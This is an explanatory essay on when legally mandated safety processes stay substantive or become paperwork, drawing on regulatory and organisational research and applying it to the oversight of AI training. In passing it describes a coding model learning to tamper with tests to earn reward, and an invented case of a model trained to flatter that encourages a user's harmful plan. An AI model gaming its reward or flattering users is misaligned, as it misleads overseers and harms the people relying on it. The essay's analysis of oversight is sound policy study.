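# When mandated safety processes stay substantive and when they become cosmetic, with application to the oversight of AI training

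## What is a mandated safety process, and what makes compliance with it cosmetic?

A mandated safety process is a series of steps that the law requires a firm to take to reduce a danger its work creates. Typically the firm must assess its risks, write a plan to reduce them, follow the plan and keep records, but the firm decides most of what the plan contains. These requirements, called process mandates, apply to meat plants, chemical works and airlines, and governments have begun to extend them to companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some firms become safer by following the process, while others produce the documents without changing how they work.

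Suppose two chemical plants file the same risk assessment, which describes a storage tank that could overheat if its cooling pump failed and lists a second pump as the remedy. The manager of one plant reads the assessment, delays the restart and buys the pump. The other plant sends the assessment to the regulator, files it away and restarts on schedule. An inspector who saw only the assessments would give both plants the same rating.

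### Rules for planning, for action and for output

Scholars call regulation by process mandate "management-based regulation", a term from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. Technology-based rules govern what the firm does by specifying the equipment it must install or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules govern output by setting a result that the firm must reach or avoid. Output here means the effects on society (pollution, injuries, illness) more than the goods for sale. Management-based rules apply earlier, at the planning stage.

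Food safety rules illustrate the difference. A technology-based rule might require a meat plant to buy a particular refrigerator, and a performance-based rule might cap the amount of *Salmonella* on its chickens. Under the management-based rule that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued in 1996, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), the plant charts its own production line, chooses the points at which to control contamination, and sets a limit for each. It also monitors the limits, decides in advance how to respond to a breach, and records all of these steps. In practice regulators mix the types, and the USDA added performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to HACCP.

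The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) notes that some professionals call management rules "performance-based", although such rules require no particular level of safety performance. The National Academies prefer the term "macro-means" because the rules require an activity (a means) directed at the whole problem instead of at one cause of it. They also classify safety case regulation as macro-means. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

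Coglianese and Lazer use a grid to explain why a government that cares about harm would regulate planning. One axis is how much it costs the government to measure output, or a good proxy for it. The other is how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time.

| | Output cheap to measure | Output costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms alike and stable** | Technology-based or performance-based rules | Technology-based rules |
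| **Firms varied or fast-changing** | Performance-based rules | Management-based rules |

An agency that can measure harm cheaply can set a target and let each firm find the least expensive way to meet it. If firms are similar, the agency can instead work out one good method and require all of them to use it. Neither option is available in the bottom right cell, where harm is costly to measure and firms differ. Firms there still know their own operations better than any inspector does, and a duty to plan makes them use that knowledge. It also makes them look for hazards they might otherwise leave unexamined because the search costs more than they expect to gain from it. Once the law has made them pay for the search, they may find changes worth making for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for process mandates is strongest in this cell, but they don't confine mandates to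 it, since good management might sometimes beat the available technology even in an industry of similar firms.

They also concede that the conditions ruling out the other two kinds of regulation make it hard for government to tell what "good management" is. If an inspector could measure the harm, she could judge a plan by its results, and if all plants were alike, she could compare each plan with a model one. Where process mandates are appropriate, she can do neither, and the easiest thing left to check is paperwork. In the early years of HACCP for seafood, the US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line it had picked was not running, so the inspectors reviewed only documents.

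### A test for cosmetic compliance

Compliance is cosmetic when a firm meets a mandate's visible requirements without changing the conduct or the risk that lawmakers meant to change. It is substantive when the findings of the process alter the firm's decisions and lower the risk. One test is whether the firm's decisions or the level of risk would differ without the process. The first chemical plant's assessment passes this test because the plant would otherwise have restarted on one pump, while the second plant restarted on one pump despite its assessment.

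The test compares a firm's decisions with and without the process, rather than with and without the law, because some firms would run the process even if no law required it. Coglianese and Lazer mention companies that follow the European Union's voluntary scheme for environmental management, which rests on the premise that pollution can be a sign of waste. If such a company's audits change what it does, its process is substantive, even if a mandate would add nothing. A single unchanged decision is weak evidence that a process is cosmetic, because an honest assessment will often find that a plan is sound. The most informative cases are those in which the finding was unwelcome and acting on it would have cost money or caused delay.

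A process can fail this test in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The firm may not do the work the process requires. In 2000 and 2001, the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth. It found significant violations of HACCP at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42, even though USDA staff were continuously on site. The 47 plants were just under 1% of those it inspected, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

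A firm may also do the work and then ignore it. Organisational scholars call this separation of formal procedures from daily work "decoupling". The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act allows it. A firm that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse their use and write a plan to reduce it, and a state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm need not carry it out. The plan is also confidential, so neighbours cannot press the firm to act on it. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is some evidence for mandatory planning, though the firms were reporting on themselves and may have carried out only a few of their projects.

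The hardest failure to see is a process that a firm carries out faithfully but that does not work. Its engineers complete every step and its managers act on every finding, but the analysis missed the real hazard or the remedy has no effect. Chemical safety is vulnerable to this failure because no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and serious accidents are rare in any case, so a plant with a flawed analysis may keep a clean record for years. The process changes decisions, perhaps expensive ones, without reducing the risk. "Cosmetic" is a slightly unfair word for this, since nobody is pretending, but the people living next to the plant are no safer than if the firm had only pretended to comply.

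A competent inspector can catch missing work by asking to see it. She can detect work that managers ignored only if she can compare the findings with the firm's later decisions. A process that is followed faithfully but doesn't work will pass both checks. She can detect that failure only with evidence about the harm the process is meant to prevent, or about something correlated with that harm.

### How developers train an AI model, and what overseers check

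A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. During training, a program repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from a target and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that distance, which is called the loss. This process does not produce a written set of rules for the model's behaviour that an inspector could read.

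Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The model becomes fluent and gains a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet reliably give helpful answers or refuse dangerous requests. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers written by people.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answers or actions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences and score answers at scale. With automated feedback, the grader may be another AI model applying written principles, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Training strengthens whatever earns a high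 score, whether or not the designers intended it, so a coding model rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to tamper with them.

Training oversight consists of checks, by people or software, on what a model is rewarded for, how it behaves during training, and whether training should continue. Staff may examine the data and the graders before a run starts. Monitoring software can search samples of the model's work for cheating or dangerous conduct, and evaluators can test saved copies of the model at intervals. Someone also needs the authority to pause or change the run. All of these checks can fail in the same ways as a hazard analysis. Nobody may read the samples, the evaluation report may arrive after managers have fixed the release date, or the monitoring software may search thoroughly for the wrong thing.

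In *Taking Training Seriously*, Coglianese and Crum (2024) give regulators a reason to pay particular attention to training. A machine-learning system finds its own solutions in the data, and training is "arguably the only time" people can influence that process. They want high-risk systems to learn from human expertise as well as raw data. Developers can add this expertise through the training examples, the design of the network, or the loss, which can include a penalty when the model departs from human judgement. For instance, a model that reads chest X-rays might learn to classify scans by the timestamp in the corner. Developers can use records of where radiologists look to train it to focus on the lungs instead.

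Their evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the human feedback in reinforcement learning, and the limits they list seem likely to apply there too. Expert guidance is expensive, so developers may skimp on it. The model also learns the experts' mistakes. Once the model outperforms the expert, the expert has less to teach it, which is a problem for a method of oversight.

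### Does AI belong in the same cell?

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that management-based regulation is often the only practical option for general-purpose AI models. The paper likens fixed rules to the guardrails along a road, and contrasts them with management-based regulation, which requires firms to keep continuous control of a technology whose path nobody can predict. AI systems vary in their uses, internal design, data and training, and all of these keep changing, so a prescriptive rule can miss its target. For example, if a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by using postcodes. Performance targets do little better, because the harmful outputs are too many, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor. There are exceptions, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test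 as any other brakes.

The argument is weaker in one respect for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the variety that Coglianese and Crum describe is in how AI is used across the economy, from cancer screening to film recommendations. There are few frontier developers, and they use similar methods. They belong in the bottom right cell mainly because those methods change quickly and because severe harms that have seldom or never happened are hard to measure. More direct rules would become feasible if the methods stopped changing so quickly or if someone found a reliable way to measure the danger.

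Another objection, made in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), is that regulation should target applications rather than general-purpose models. The paper argues that these models share no common purpose, only technical properties such as size and computing power, so rules aimed at them come out "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". That is a fair description of how a vague process mandate fails. But rules for applications cannot cover training, which happens before an application exists. Legislators have gone ahead anyway. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counts three US states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit severe risks.

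Coglianese and Crum, who support management-based regulation, warn that without continuing oversight organisations may "go through the motions" and produce the required analyses and plans as a formality. They conclude that somebody must audit the firms, and that auditors need information about a model's training and operation to examine it. Coglianese adds in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that firms that take their duties seriously at first may let them turn into "rote paperwork exercises over time". He wants regulators who can judge the quality of a firm's management. The National Academies likewise tell regulators to consider their own ability to enforce such rules before adopting them.

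Four conditions might keep a mandated safety process substantive. The first is that the process is linked to outcomes, so that a firm and its regulator can discover when a faithful effort is not working. The second is that the regulator has the skill to judge a safety analysis as well as confirm that one exists. The third is adversarial review, in which people with the task and the incentive to find flaws examine the firm's safety claims. The fourth is that a firm faces consequences both for skipping the process and for running it but disregarding the result.

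## When does it pay a firm to comply only on paper?

Complying only on paper pays when a firm expects a substantive safety process to cost more than a cosmetic one. Managers who make this calculation need not be malicious, and they may understand the danger well. A process can also become cosmetic without anyone intending it, but the deliberate case is easier to analyse. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice as two decisions, first whether to plan and then whether to act on the plan.

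### The two-stage model

Planning, which includes the risk assessment, costs the firm Cp. A firm that skips planning faces an expected penalty P1, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A firm that plans but doesn't carry out the plan faces an expected penalty P2. A firm that carries out its plan receives M, the private benefits of doing so minus the cost. M may be negative, and the firm learns M only by planning.

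| What the firm does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Does not plan | −P1 |
| Plans but does not carry out the plan | −Cp − P2 |
| Plans and carries out the plan | −Cp + M |

The second decision, whether to carry out the plan, is simpler. The firm has already spent Cp, so it carries out the plan if M is greater than −P2. If a remedy would lose the firm $1 million, the firm goes ahead when the expected penalty for shelving it is $1.5 million and shelves it when that penalty is $0.5 million.

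At the first decision the firm does not yet know M, but it knows that it will later take the better of M and −P2. It therefore plans if the average value of that better option, less the cost of planning, is greater than −P1:

E[max(M, −P2)] − Cp > −P1

Raising P1 makes planning more attractive. Raising P2 makes a firm more likely to act on a plan it already has, but also makes planning less attractive, because the plan may now commit the firm to something expensive.

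Coglianese and Lazer sort firms by what they would do if both penalties were zero.

| Scenario | Would the firm plan? | Would it carry out the plan? | What government must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Nothing | The EU's voluntary environmental scheme |
| B | No | Yes | Planning | The Massachusetts toxics law |
| C | Yes | No | Implementation | Environmental management systems that turn up costly pollution cuts |
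| D | No | No | Both | HACCP in meat plants |

In scenario A the firm expects the search to pay for itself. In scenario B the firm doesn't expect this, but the remedies prove profitable once the law has made it search, which is the premise of the Massachusetts law. The regulator's job is fairly easy there, because she can check whether the firm hired trained people and studied the causes of its hazards, then rely on the firm's own interest to get the remedies adopted.

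In scenario C, a firm searching for savings instead finds a way to cut pollution that would lose it money but benefit its neighbours by more than the cut costs. The firm has already paid for a serious search, so the regulator can trust the quality of the analysis, but she cannot trust the firm to report what it found. She needs to see the underlying data, judge whether the firm's plan follows from them, and check that the firm carries it out.

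Scenario D, in which a firm gains little from either planning or carrying out its plan, is the hardest for the regulator, and Coglianese and Lazer think it is probably the most common. Food contamination, for example, is difficult to trace to a particular plant, so a plant gains little by preventing it. The regulator therefore has to check both steps. If she can check only whether firms carry out their plans, they will write plans that are cheap to carry out, and if she can check only the planning, they will write good plans and not carry them out.

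### Why a duty to fix can discourage looking

Coglianese and Lazer give a numerical example in which enforcement backfires. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects no gain. The expected benefit is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff falls to $100,000 − $200,000, a loss of $100,000 before the cost of planning. The firm therefore prefers not to plan, and the public gets neither the profitable improvement nor the costly one.

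A penalty for failing to plan could reverse this. If planning cost $50,000, for instance, P1 would have to exceed $150,000. But a firm can avoid the penalty with anything that passes for a plan. In the model a firm either plans or does not, whereas real firms also choose how hard to look for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer expect some firms to spend as little as they can on analysis. They also point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, especially if the hazard is expensive to fix. A firm's inside knowledge qualifies it to do the planning, but also helps it judge which hazards it can leave out without being caught.

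### A worked example: the shallow assessment

This example and its numbers are invented. A law requires an AI developer to check, before a large training run, whether the programs that score the model's work would reward cheating. There is a 30% chance that the programs have a serious fault. The law requires the developer to fix any fault it finds, which would mean rebuilding the programs and delaying the run. This would cost $15 million, net of what the developer would gain from a better model. The developer can choose a full assessment, which always finds the fault if there is one, or a shallow one, which seldom does.

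| | Full assessment | Shallow assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the assessment | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Chance that there is a fault and the developer finds it | 30% | 2% |
| Expected cost of repairs | $4.5 million | $0.3 million |
| **Total expected cost** | **$6.5 million** | **$0.5 million** |
| Chance that there is a fault and the developer misses it | 0% | 28% |

The shallow assessment saves the developer $6 million on average. Of this, $1.8 million comes from the cheaper assessment and $4.2 million from not making repairs that the developer never learns it needs. Even if the government paid the whole bill for the full assessment, the developer would expect to save $4 million by choosing the shallow one.

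Suppose next that the developer expects to pay a sanction S whenever it misses a fault. The full assessment is then cheaper if 0.28 × S exceeds $6 million, or S exceeds about $21.4 million. S is an average over all missed faults, including those nobody ever traces. If only one missed fault in ten were traced, the developer would have to lose more than $214 million for each traced fault.

If a missed fault would do less than $21.4 million of harm to other people, the full assessment costs more than it is worth to society as well, and a shallow one is the sensible choice. A shallow assessment is a problem only when the harm is large and the developer does not expect to pay for it.

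The alternative to waiting for harm is to have a reviewer who can recognise a shallow assessment by reading it. She has to examine how the developer looked for faults, since she can't learn much from the result alone. A full assessment would report no fault 70% of the time and a shallow one 98% of the time. Sending bad work back is also not enough. A developer that she caught would pay $6.7 million in all (the wasted $0.2 million plus the expected cost of doing the job properly), against $0.5 million if it got away with it. A shallow assessment is therefore cheaper on average unless she catches about 97% of them. Adding a $6 million fine would lower that threshold to about half. A skilled reviewer therefore achieves much more if the firm is also penalised when caught.

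### Rewards for visible compliance

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that American law had made paper compliance attractive on a large scale. She examined the programmes of ethics codes, training and hotlines that companies run to stop employees from breaking the law. In most of her examples, the law does not require these programmes but treats a firm more leniently after a violation if it had one, which creates much the same incentive as a mandate.

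The clearest case is the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which the US Sentencing Commission adopted in 1991. A judge multiplies a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable the organisation was. An "effective" compliance programme can cut the fine by up to 60%. Such a programme must include a code of conduct, training, monitoring, a safe way to report violations and a senior person in charge. Any company can buy these things, but a court that sees the programme only after a violation will find it much harder to judge whether the programme had been preventing other violations.

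Krawiec argues that a firm that profits from breaking the law can copy the visible parts of a good compliance programme and reduce its liability without changing its conduct. She adds that an honest firm has to buy the same parts, whether or not they help, because it would face harsh treatment without them if an employee broke the law. In a companion article, *Organizational Misconduct*, she concludes that any system of liability based on compliance structures is likely to fail, because courts and agencies know too little about whether the structures work.

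From 1994 to 2001, judges gave the sentencing discount to only two organisations, so it seems a weak incentive, which counts against Krawiec's argument. She answers that most of the organisations judges sentence are small, cannot afford elaborate programmes, and are ineligible because their senior managers took part in the crime. She adds that large companies usually settle before sentencing, and that their programmes help them in those negotiations. This is plausible, but it means that much of the reward is hard to measure.

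She also explains how "effective" came to mean what it did. Legislators leave gaps in the law, and firms and their advisers (lawyers, consultants and personnel managers) are the first to fill them. The firms want to change as little as possible, and the advisers benefit when a legal risk looks large and they sell the remedy. In the 1980s personnel journals warned of an explosion of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal, when the research organisation RAND put the annual cost of jury trials in such cases at $2.56 per worker.

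Krawiec's main illustration is the grievance procedure, a company's internal channel for complaints of discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and two colleagues read the professional journals of 1964 to 1989 and found writers promising employers that courts would reward such procedures. The promise had almost no legal basis. Before 1986, employers had raised this defence in only 13 discrimination cases, and only six of the courts were at all willing to consider it. Employers followed the advice anyway. In 1986 the Supreme Court remarked that a better procedure might have helped the bank in the case before it. In the 116 later cases that Edelman's team found, 91% of the courts accepted that a well-designed procedure could protect an employer, and in 36% the employer's procedure did protect it. When the Court made the defence official in 1998, the legal standard was a practice that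 advisers had recommended and employers had copied from one another, and nobody had shown that it reduced discrimination.

Krawiec concedes that it may have done so. Researchers can count complaints but not acts of discrimination. The procedures increased internal complaints, probably because employees felt safer making them.

### Did the programmes work?

Krawiec claimed in 2003 that there was little evidence that compliance programmes deterred misconduct, which was fair at the time. She could find only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, and none showed a deterrent effect. In one of them, Marie McKendall and two colleagues compared companies' programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. The programmes did not reduce violations, and companies with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeated ones. McKendall's team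 suspected that managers were using the programmes as a shield. Companies that kept getting into trouble may also have adopted programmes in response.

These studies may also understate the effect of real programmes, because they compare firms that have a programme with firms that don't. If some of the programmes exist only on paper, the average effect may be small even if the real ones work well. It is more informative to compare firms that all have a programme but use it to different degrees.

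In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They counted the reports, measured how much information each contained, and recorded how often managers opened them. Their summary, *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, appears on the website of NAVEX, a company that sells whistleblowing hotlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to outside authorities. These associations may not be causal, since well-managed companies may both use their hotlines and stay out of court for other reasons. But the finding fits the idea that a system does some good when people use it.

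Stubben and Welch write in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) that a large number of internal reports does not necessarily mean that a company has more problems. A regulator who counted every report against a company would favour companies whose hotlines receive none.

Reviews of the wider research are less encouraging. In *Building Better Compliance*, Coglianese concludes that compliance management systems have improved compliance only slightly, if at all. He also cites Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin's study of companies that prosecutors had charged more than once, which found no link between reoffending and requirements for audits or outside monitors. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on legal and regulatory deterrents generally. They found that regulation had mixed effects on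 companies, that there was a small but consistent effect when authorities combined several measures, and that the evidence was poor overall.

Krawiec's claim therefore needs a modest correction. Compliance programmes seem to help a little on average, and perhaps a good deal more where managers pay attention to them. Her argument about incentives still holds, because it depends on whether a court or agency can tell good programmes from bad ones. Soltes (2018) observes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* that even a firm's own managers struggle to do so. The US Justice Department has at least recognised the problem, since it hired a specialist to help judge whether companies' programmes work (Soltes, *The Difficulty of Being Good*).

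Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, describe a "compliance trap" that helps explain why the evidence on compliance programmes is still thin after decades of spending. The trap closely resembles the choice between a full and a shallow assessment. A company that tests its programme may discover that it doesn't work, and will then have created a record that prosecutors and plaintiffs can use against it. The compliance staff may also have to admit that they wasted money. It can therefore be rational for everyone involved to hope the programme works and never check. Garrett and Mitchell found that almost all Fortune 100 companies publicly describe an extensive compliance apparatus, but few disclose any systematic attempt to assess its effects. Some may test but keep the results private for the same reasons.

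Enforcers can also make the mistake of treating effective compliance methods as a company's trade secret. The engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty to violating US anti-bribery law in 2008. Outside monitors then reviewed its new compliance programme for four years. When journalists asked for the monitors' reports in 2014, the Justice Department opposed their release. It argued, among other things, that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. But that might have been a reason to publish them, since they could have helped other companies prevent bribery.

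Garrett and Mitchell propose requiring companies to report on their efforts to test their programmes, while keeping the test data privileged and barring litigants from using the reports. Companies would then face less legal risk in finding out whether their programmes work. Watchdog groups tend to resist such protections because they fear that companies will use them to conceal wrongdoing, a reasonable fear if nobody outside the company can check that the tests were serious.

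### Other reasons to take safety seriously

One objection is that firms care about more than legal penalties. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a food company whose products are known to make people ill will not stay in business long. Engineers have professional standards, and few managers want an accident on their conscience. Krawiec herself thinks most corporate managers are sincerely committed to preventing violations.

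Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, whose research Coglianese describes in *Building Better Compliance*, found that companies respond to pressure from the law, from markets and investors, and from local communities and activists. They sorted companies into five groups, from "laggards" to "true believers" who consistently do more than the law requires. So not every firm facing the numbers in the invented example would necessarily choose the shallow assessment.

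The model can include most of these motives. If the AI developer expected a missed fault to cost it $10 million in lost customers, the legal sanction would need to be only the remaining $11.4 million. Professional norms can have a stronger effect, because an engineer who refuses to sign a shallow assessment may prevent the firm from complying only on paper.

The motives are weakest, however, in the cases that most justify process mandates. Customers can punish a firm only for harm they can trace to it, which is why meat plants fall into scenario D. Managers can also benefit from misconduct while bearing few of the losses, as Krawiec notes. For example, an executive who earns a bonus for launching on time may have left before the fault appears.

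Social pressure seems to have a limited effect on firms. Coglianese finds that even when studies detect a change in firms' behaviour, it is often quite modest. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton found that the largest falls in pollution, 80 to 90% for certain discharges, came in response to regulation. Good intentions are also expensive when rivals don't share them. In the invented example, a conscientious developer spends $6 million more on average than a rival that barely looks, and it gets no credit for the difference if customers and regulators cannot tell the two assessments apart.

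## How does a process become empty without anyone intending it?

A safety process can lose its effect even if no manager has ever considered choosing a shallow assessment over a real one. Sociologists have studied how this happens since the 1970s. They start from the observation that an organisation needs approval from people who can rarely see the work itself.

### Procedures that make an organisation look well run

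Theories of organisation used to assume that firms have departments, rules and plans because these help coordinate work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that firms also have these structures because they make an organisation look properly run.

Their argument begins with shared beliefs about how a responsible organisation behaves, such as the belief that a large employer should have a safety department. They call these beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown them to be true. An organisation that adopts the expected structure finds it easier to raise money and keep its supporters, while one that doesn't may look negligent. A company may even employ economists whose analyses nobody reads, because if a plan fails, the managers can show that they planned prudently.

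General rules may not fit the work in a particular case. A curriculum that the government requires, for example, may not suit a school's pupils. A school that refused the curriculum, or openly admitted that it didn't fit, would lose support. Meyer and Rowan expect the school to keep the required structure without making the actual work follow it, a practice called decoupling. Managers leave the details to professionals, state their goals vaguely and avoid data on results. A hospital, for example, may pay more attention to treating patients than to how many it cures.

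The gap persists because people assume their colleagues are acting in good faith. A close inspection would imply that somebody might not be, and it could turn up something embarrassing, so managers keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments also accept credentials at face value, because this is more stable than checking.

None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent", since staff who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. A chemical plant with a useless written procedure may still be safe because its operators are competent. But the procedure hasn't made it safe, and reading it wouldn't show whether the operators are competent.

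The theory predicts that decoupling will be most common where results are hard to judge, which is also where Coglianese and Lazer think the case for process mandates is strongest. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker cannot let its procedures drift far from its production. What a school has taught someone is much harder to inspect, so a school can survive for years on the right classifications and certificates. However, the article is a work of theory, offering illustrations and hypotheses for other researchers to test.

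### Work that an auditor can check

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that more auditing can make the problem worse. Auditing had by then spread in Britain from company accounts to medicine, education and the environment, and Power thought it changed the organisations being audited.

An auditor who visits a hospital examines its system for checking its own work, because she can't watch every operation and probably couldn't judge one if she did. That system has to leave records for her to examine. The hospital therefore creates targets, files and committees, and gradually arranges itself so that somebody can audit it.

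In Scotland, for example, a 2003 Act requires local councils to secure "best value", which it defines as continuous improvement in their performance. *Making Management Auditable* (Arnaboldi and Lapsley, 2008) quotes the chairman of the national audit body, who said openly that the job was "not about auditing outputs but auditing the process". Auditors were to look for things like business plans that officials had prepared, scrutinised and monitored.

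Power thought that audits of this kind could fail in two opposite ways. One is decoupling, in which the audit changes nothing. The organisation appoints audit officers and an audit committee to deal with the auditors, and everyone else carries on as before. British hospitals, for example, once had a target for the percentage of senior doctors who received a yearly appraisal, regardless of what the appraisal contained. Gerry McGivern and Ewan Ferlie (2007) found that doctors treated the appraisal as a box to tick.

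The other is colonisation, in which the audit does reach the work and shifts it towards whatever an auditor can check. The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, describe this from inside a university. They felt constant pressure to attend to what auditors measured, such as efficiency savings, which took time away from teaching, research and the care of students.

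In a chemical plant, decoupling would produce a register of hazards that the engineers ignore. Colonisation would produce engineers who diligently update the register but overlook any hazard that doesn't fit its columns. An inspector would probably find the colonised plant more reassuring, since its staff know the register well and use it every day. The process has changed what they do, as a substantive process should, but it may not have made the plant safer.

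Organisations seldom reach either extreme. As Arnaboldi and Lapsley summarise the book, Power doubted an organisation could keep auditors away from its core work forever, and thought complete colonisation was rare because staff resist it.

### How much evidence did Power have?

Power's argument is likely to persuade anyone who has filled in a pointless form, which is a reason to be careful with it. Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in *In Search of the Audit Society*, noted that researchers had gathered very little empirical evidence about the phenomenon he describes. They drew on interviews with auditors, inspectors and the people being examined in health care, the police and schools, and concluded that auditing was only one part of a wider growth in performance measurement. They also doubted the value of public audit, so they were not writing in its defence.

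*There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) criticises a 1994 paper by Power. Maltby objects that Power declines to define an audit, so almost anything with "audit" in its name can count as evidence. Her sharper complaint is that his argument makes disagreement look like gullibility, because anyone who asks for better audits seems to have fallen for the ritual. Yet some audits do find problems. Maltby cites Ernst & Young's 1997 audit of a Nike factory in Vietnam, which disclosed lethal dangers to workers, as a case in which a company paid for an audit and got an unwelcome answer.

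Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three criticisms of the book: that it concentrated on Britain, that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and that it had no theory of how the effects persist. Sampling on the dependent variable means studying mainly cases in which the effect occurred. A researcher who visits only organisations with empty audits can learn how audits become empty but not how often they do. The Scottish study supports Power's thesis but does little to answer the criticism about Britain. An inspector can still use the theory to identify what might go wrong, as long as she doesn't assume that it usually does.

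### How a firm's habits become the meaning of the law

The organisations Meyer and Rowan describe mostly respond to outside expectations, although powerful ones also try to shape the rules. Lauren Edelman built a theory of law around such attempts. Krawiec's argument about incentives drew on Edelman's early research on grievance procedures, but the theory in Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) does not require anyone to be gaming the system.

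The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers without defining it. This left room for advisers to recommend grievance procedures, employers to adopt them, and courts to accept them as part of compliance. Edelman applies the same theory to anti-discrimination policies and special offices, and calls all three symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law whether or not they achieve its purpose.

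The same stages could empty a rule about AI. Suppose a law says only that "humans shall review training feedback". Its sponsors have in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people called raters compare the model's answers. If raters tend to prefer flattery, the model will learn to flatter, and the sponsors want somebody to notice.

The law doesn't specify which humans should do the reviewing, how much feedback they should read, or what they should do if they dislike it. A developer's lawyers still have to advise the company, so they write a memo emphasizing the risk of a lawsuit and tell the company to make sure it can prove that a review took place. Other law firms give much the same advice, and people at conferences start to call the statute's requirement "documented human review."

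The developer then writes a policy and appoints a head of feedback review. Each week, two reviewers each read 200 of the 300,000 comparisons and sign a form. Staff who leave for rival companies take the idea of the form with them, and investors soon expect to see one.

Next, managers adapt the review to things they already care about, which Edelman calls the managerialisation of law. The company pays for the comparisons, so it wants to know whether its raters are quick and whether they agree with one another, and the form ends up covering speed and agreement. Reviewers then look for disagreement and can miss comparisons that reward flattery over accuracy, because raters who share a taste for flattery agree with one another. This can happen even when the sample is large enough to include such comparisons. If they made up 1% of the total, a random sample of 400 would include at least one 98%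 of the time.

An engineer who suspects the model has become too eager to please takes her worry to the head of feedback review. He looks up that month's forms, finds them complete and tells her, truthfully, that people have reviewed the feedback. She drops the matter. Edelman considers this stage somewhat important because internal procedures influence what employees think the law requires and whether they complain.

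Some years later the model encourages a user in a disastrous plan, and a court has to decide whether the developer broke the law. The judge, who knows little about training AI models, hears an expert testify that every major developer uses the form, and rules that the company complied. Edelman observed something similar in discrimination cases, where judges first mentioned employers' structures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually deferred to them. After the ruling in the invented case, the regulator issues guidance recommending a signed weekly record, and from then on a signed form satisfies the law.

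Nobody in this story tried to evade anything, although several people had reason to be content with the outcome. The judge could have learned more by asking how often a review had led the developer to discard feedback, change its instructions to raters or delay a run.

### The law as a questionnaire

Software can now do some of the interpreting that Edelman attributed to lawyers and personnel managers. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A small company without a lawyer can answer questions on a free website to find out how the Act applies to it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

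Ten of the 12 tools covered the Act's rules on which systems are prohibited and which are high-risk, but only five covered its requirement of human oversight. Six of the tools were branching questionnaires, which choose each question based on the previous answer. None of these covered human oversight, including the European Commission's. The omission may be innocent, since a few questions can establish what a system is for, but judging whether people can really oversee it takes evidence about its design and about how they work. A tool meant only to classify a system is finished once it names the category, but its user may stop there too, without assessing oversight.

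The tools also depend heavily on users' answers. Tao and colleagues did not see any of the 12 tools check whether those answers made sense before drawing a legal conclusion. One chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then changed the classification to high-risk when the user objected. This correction offers limited reassurance because a user can also object to a correct answer.

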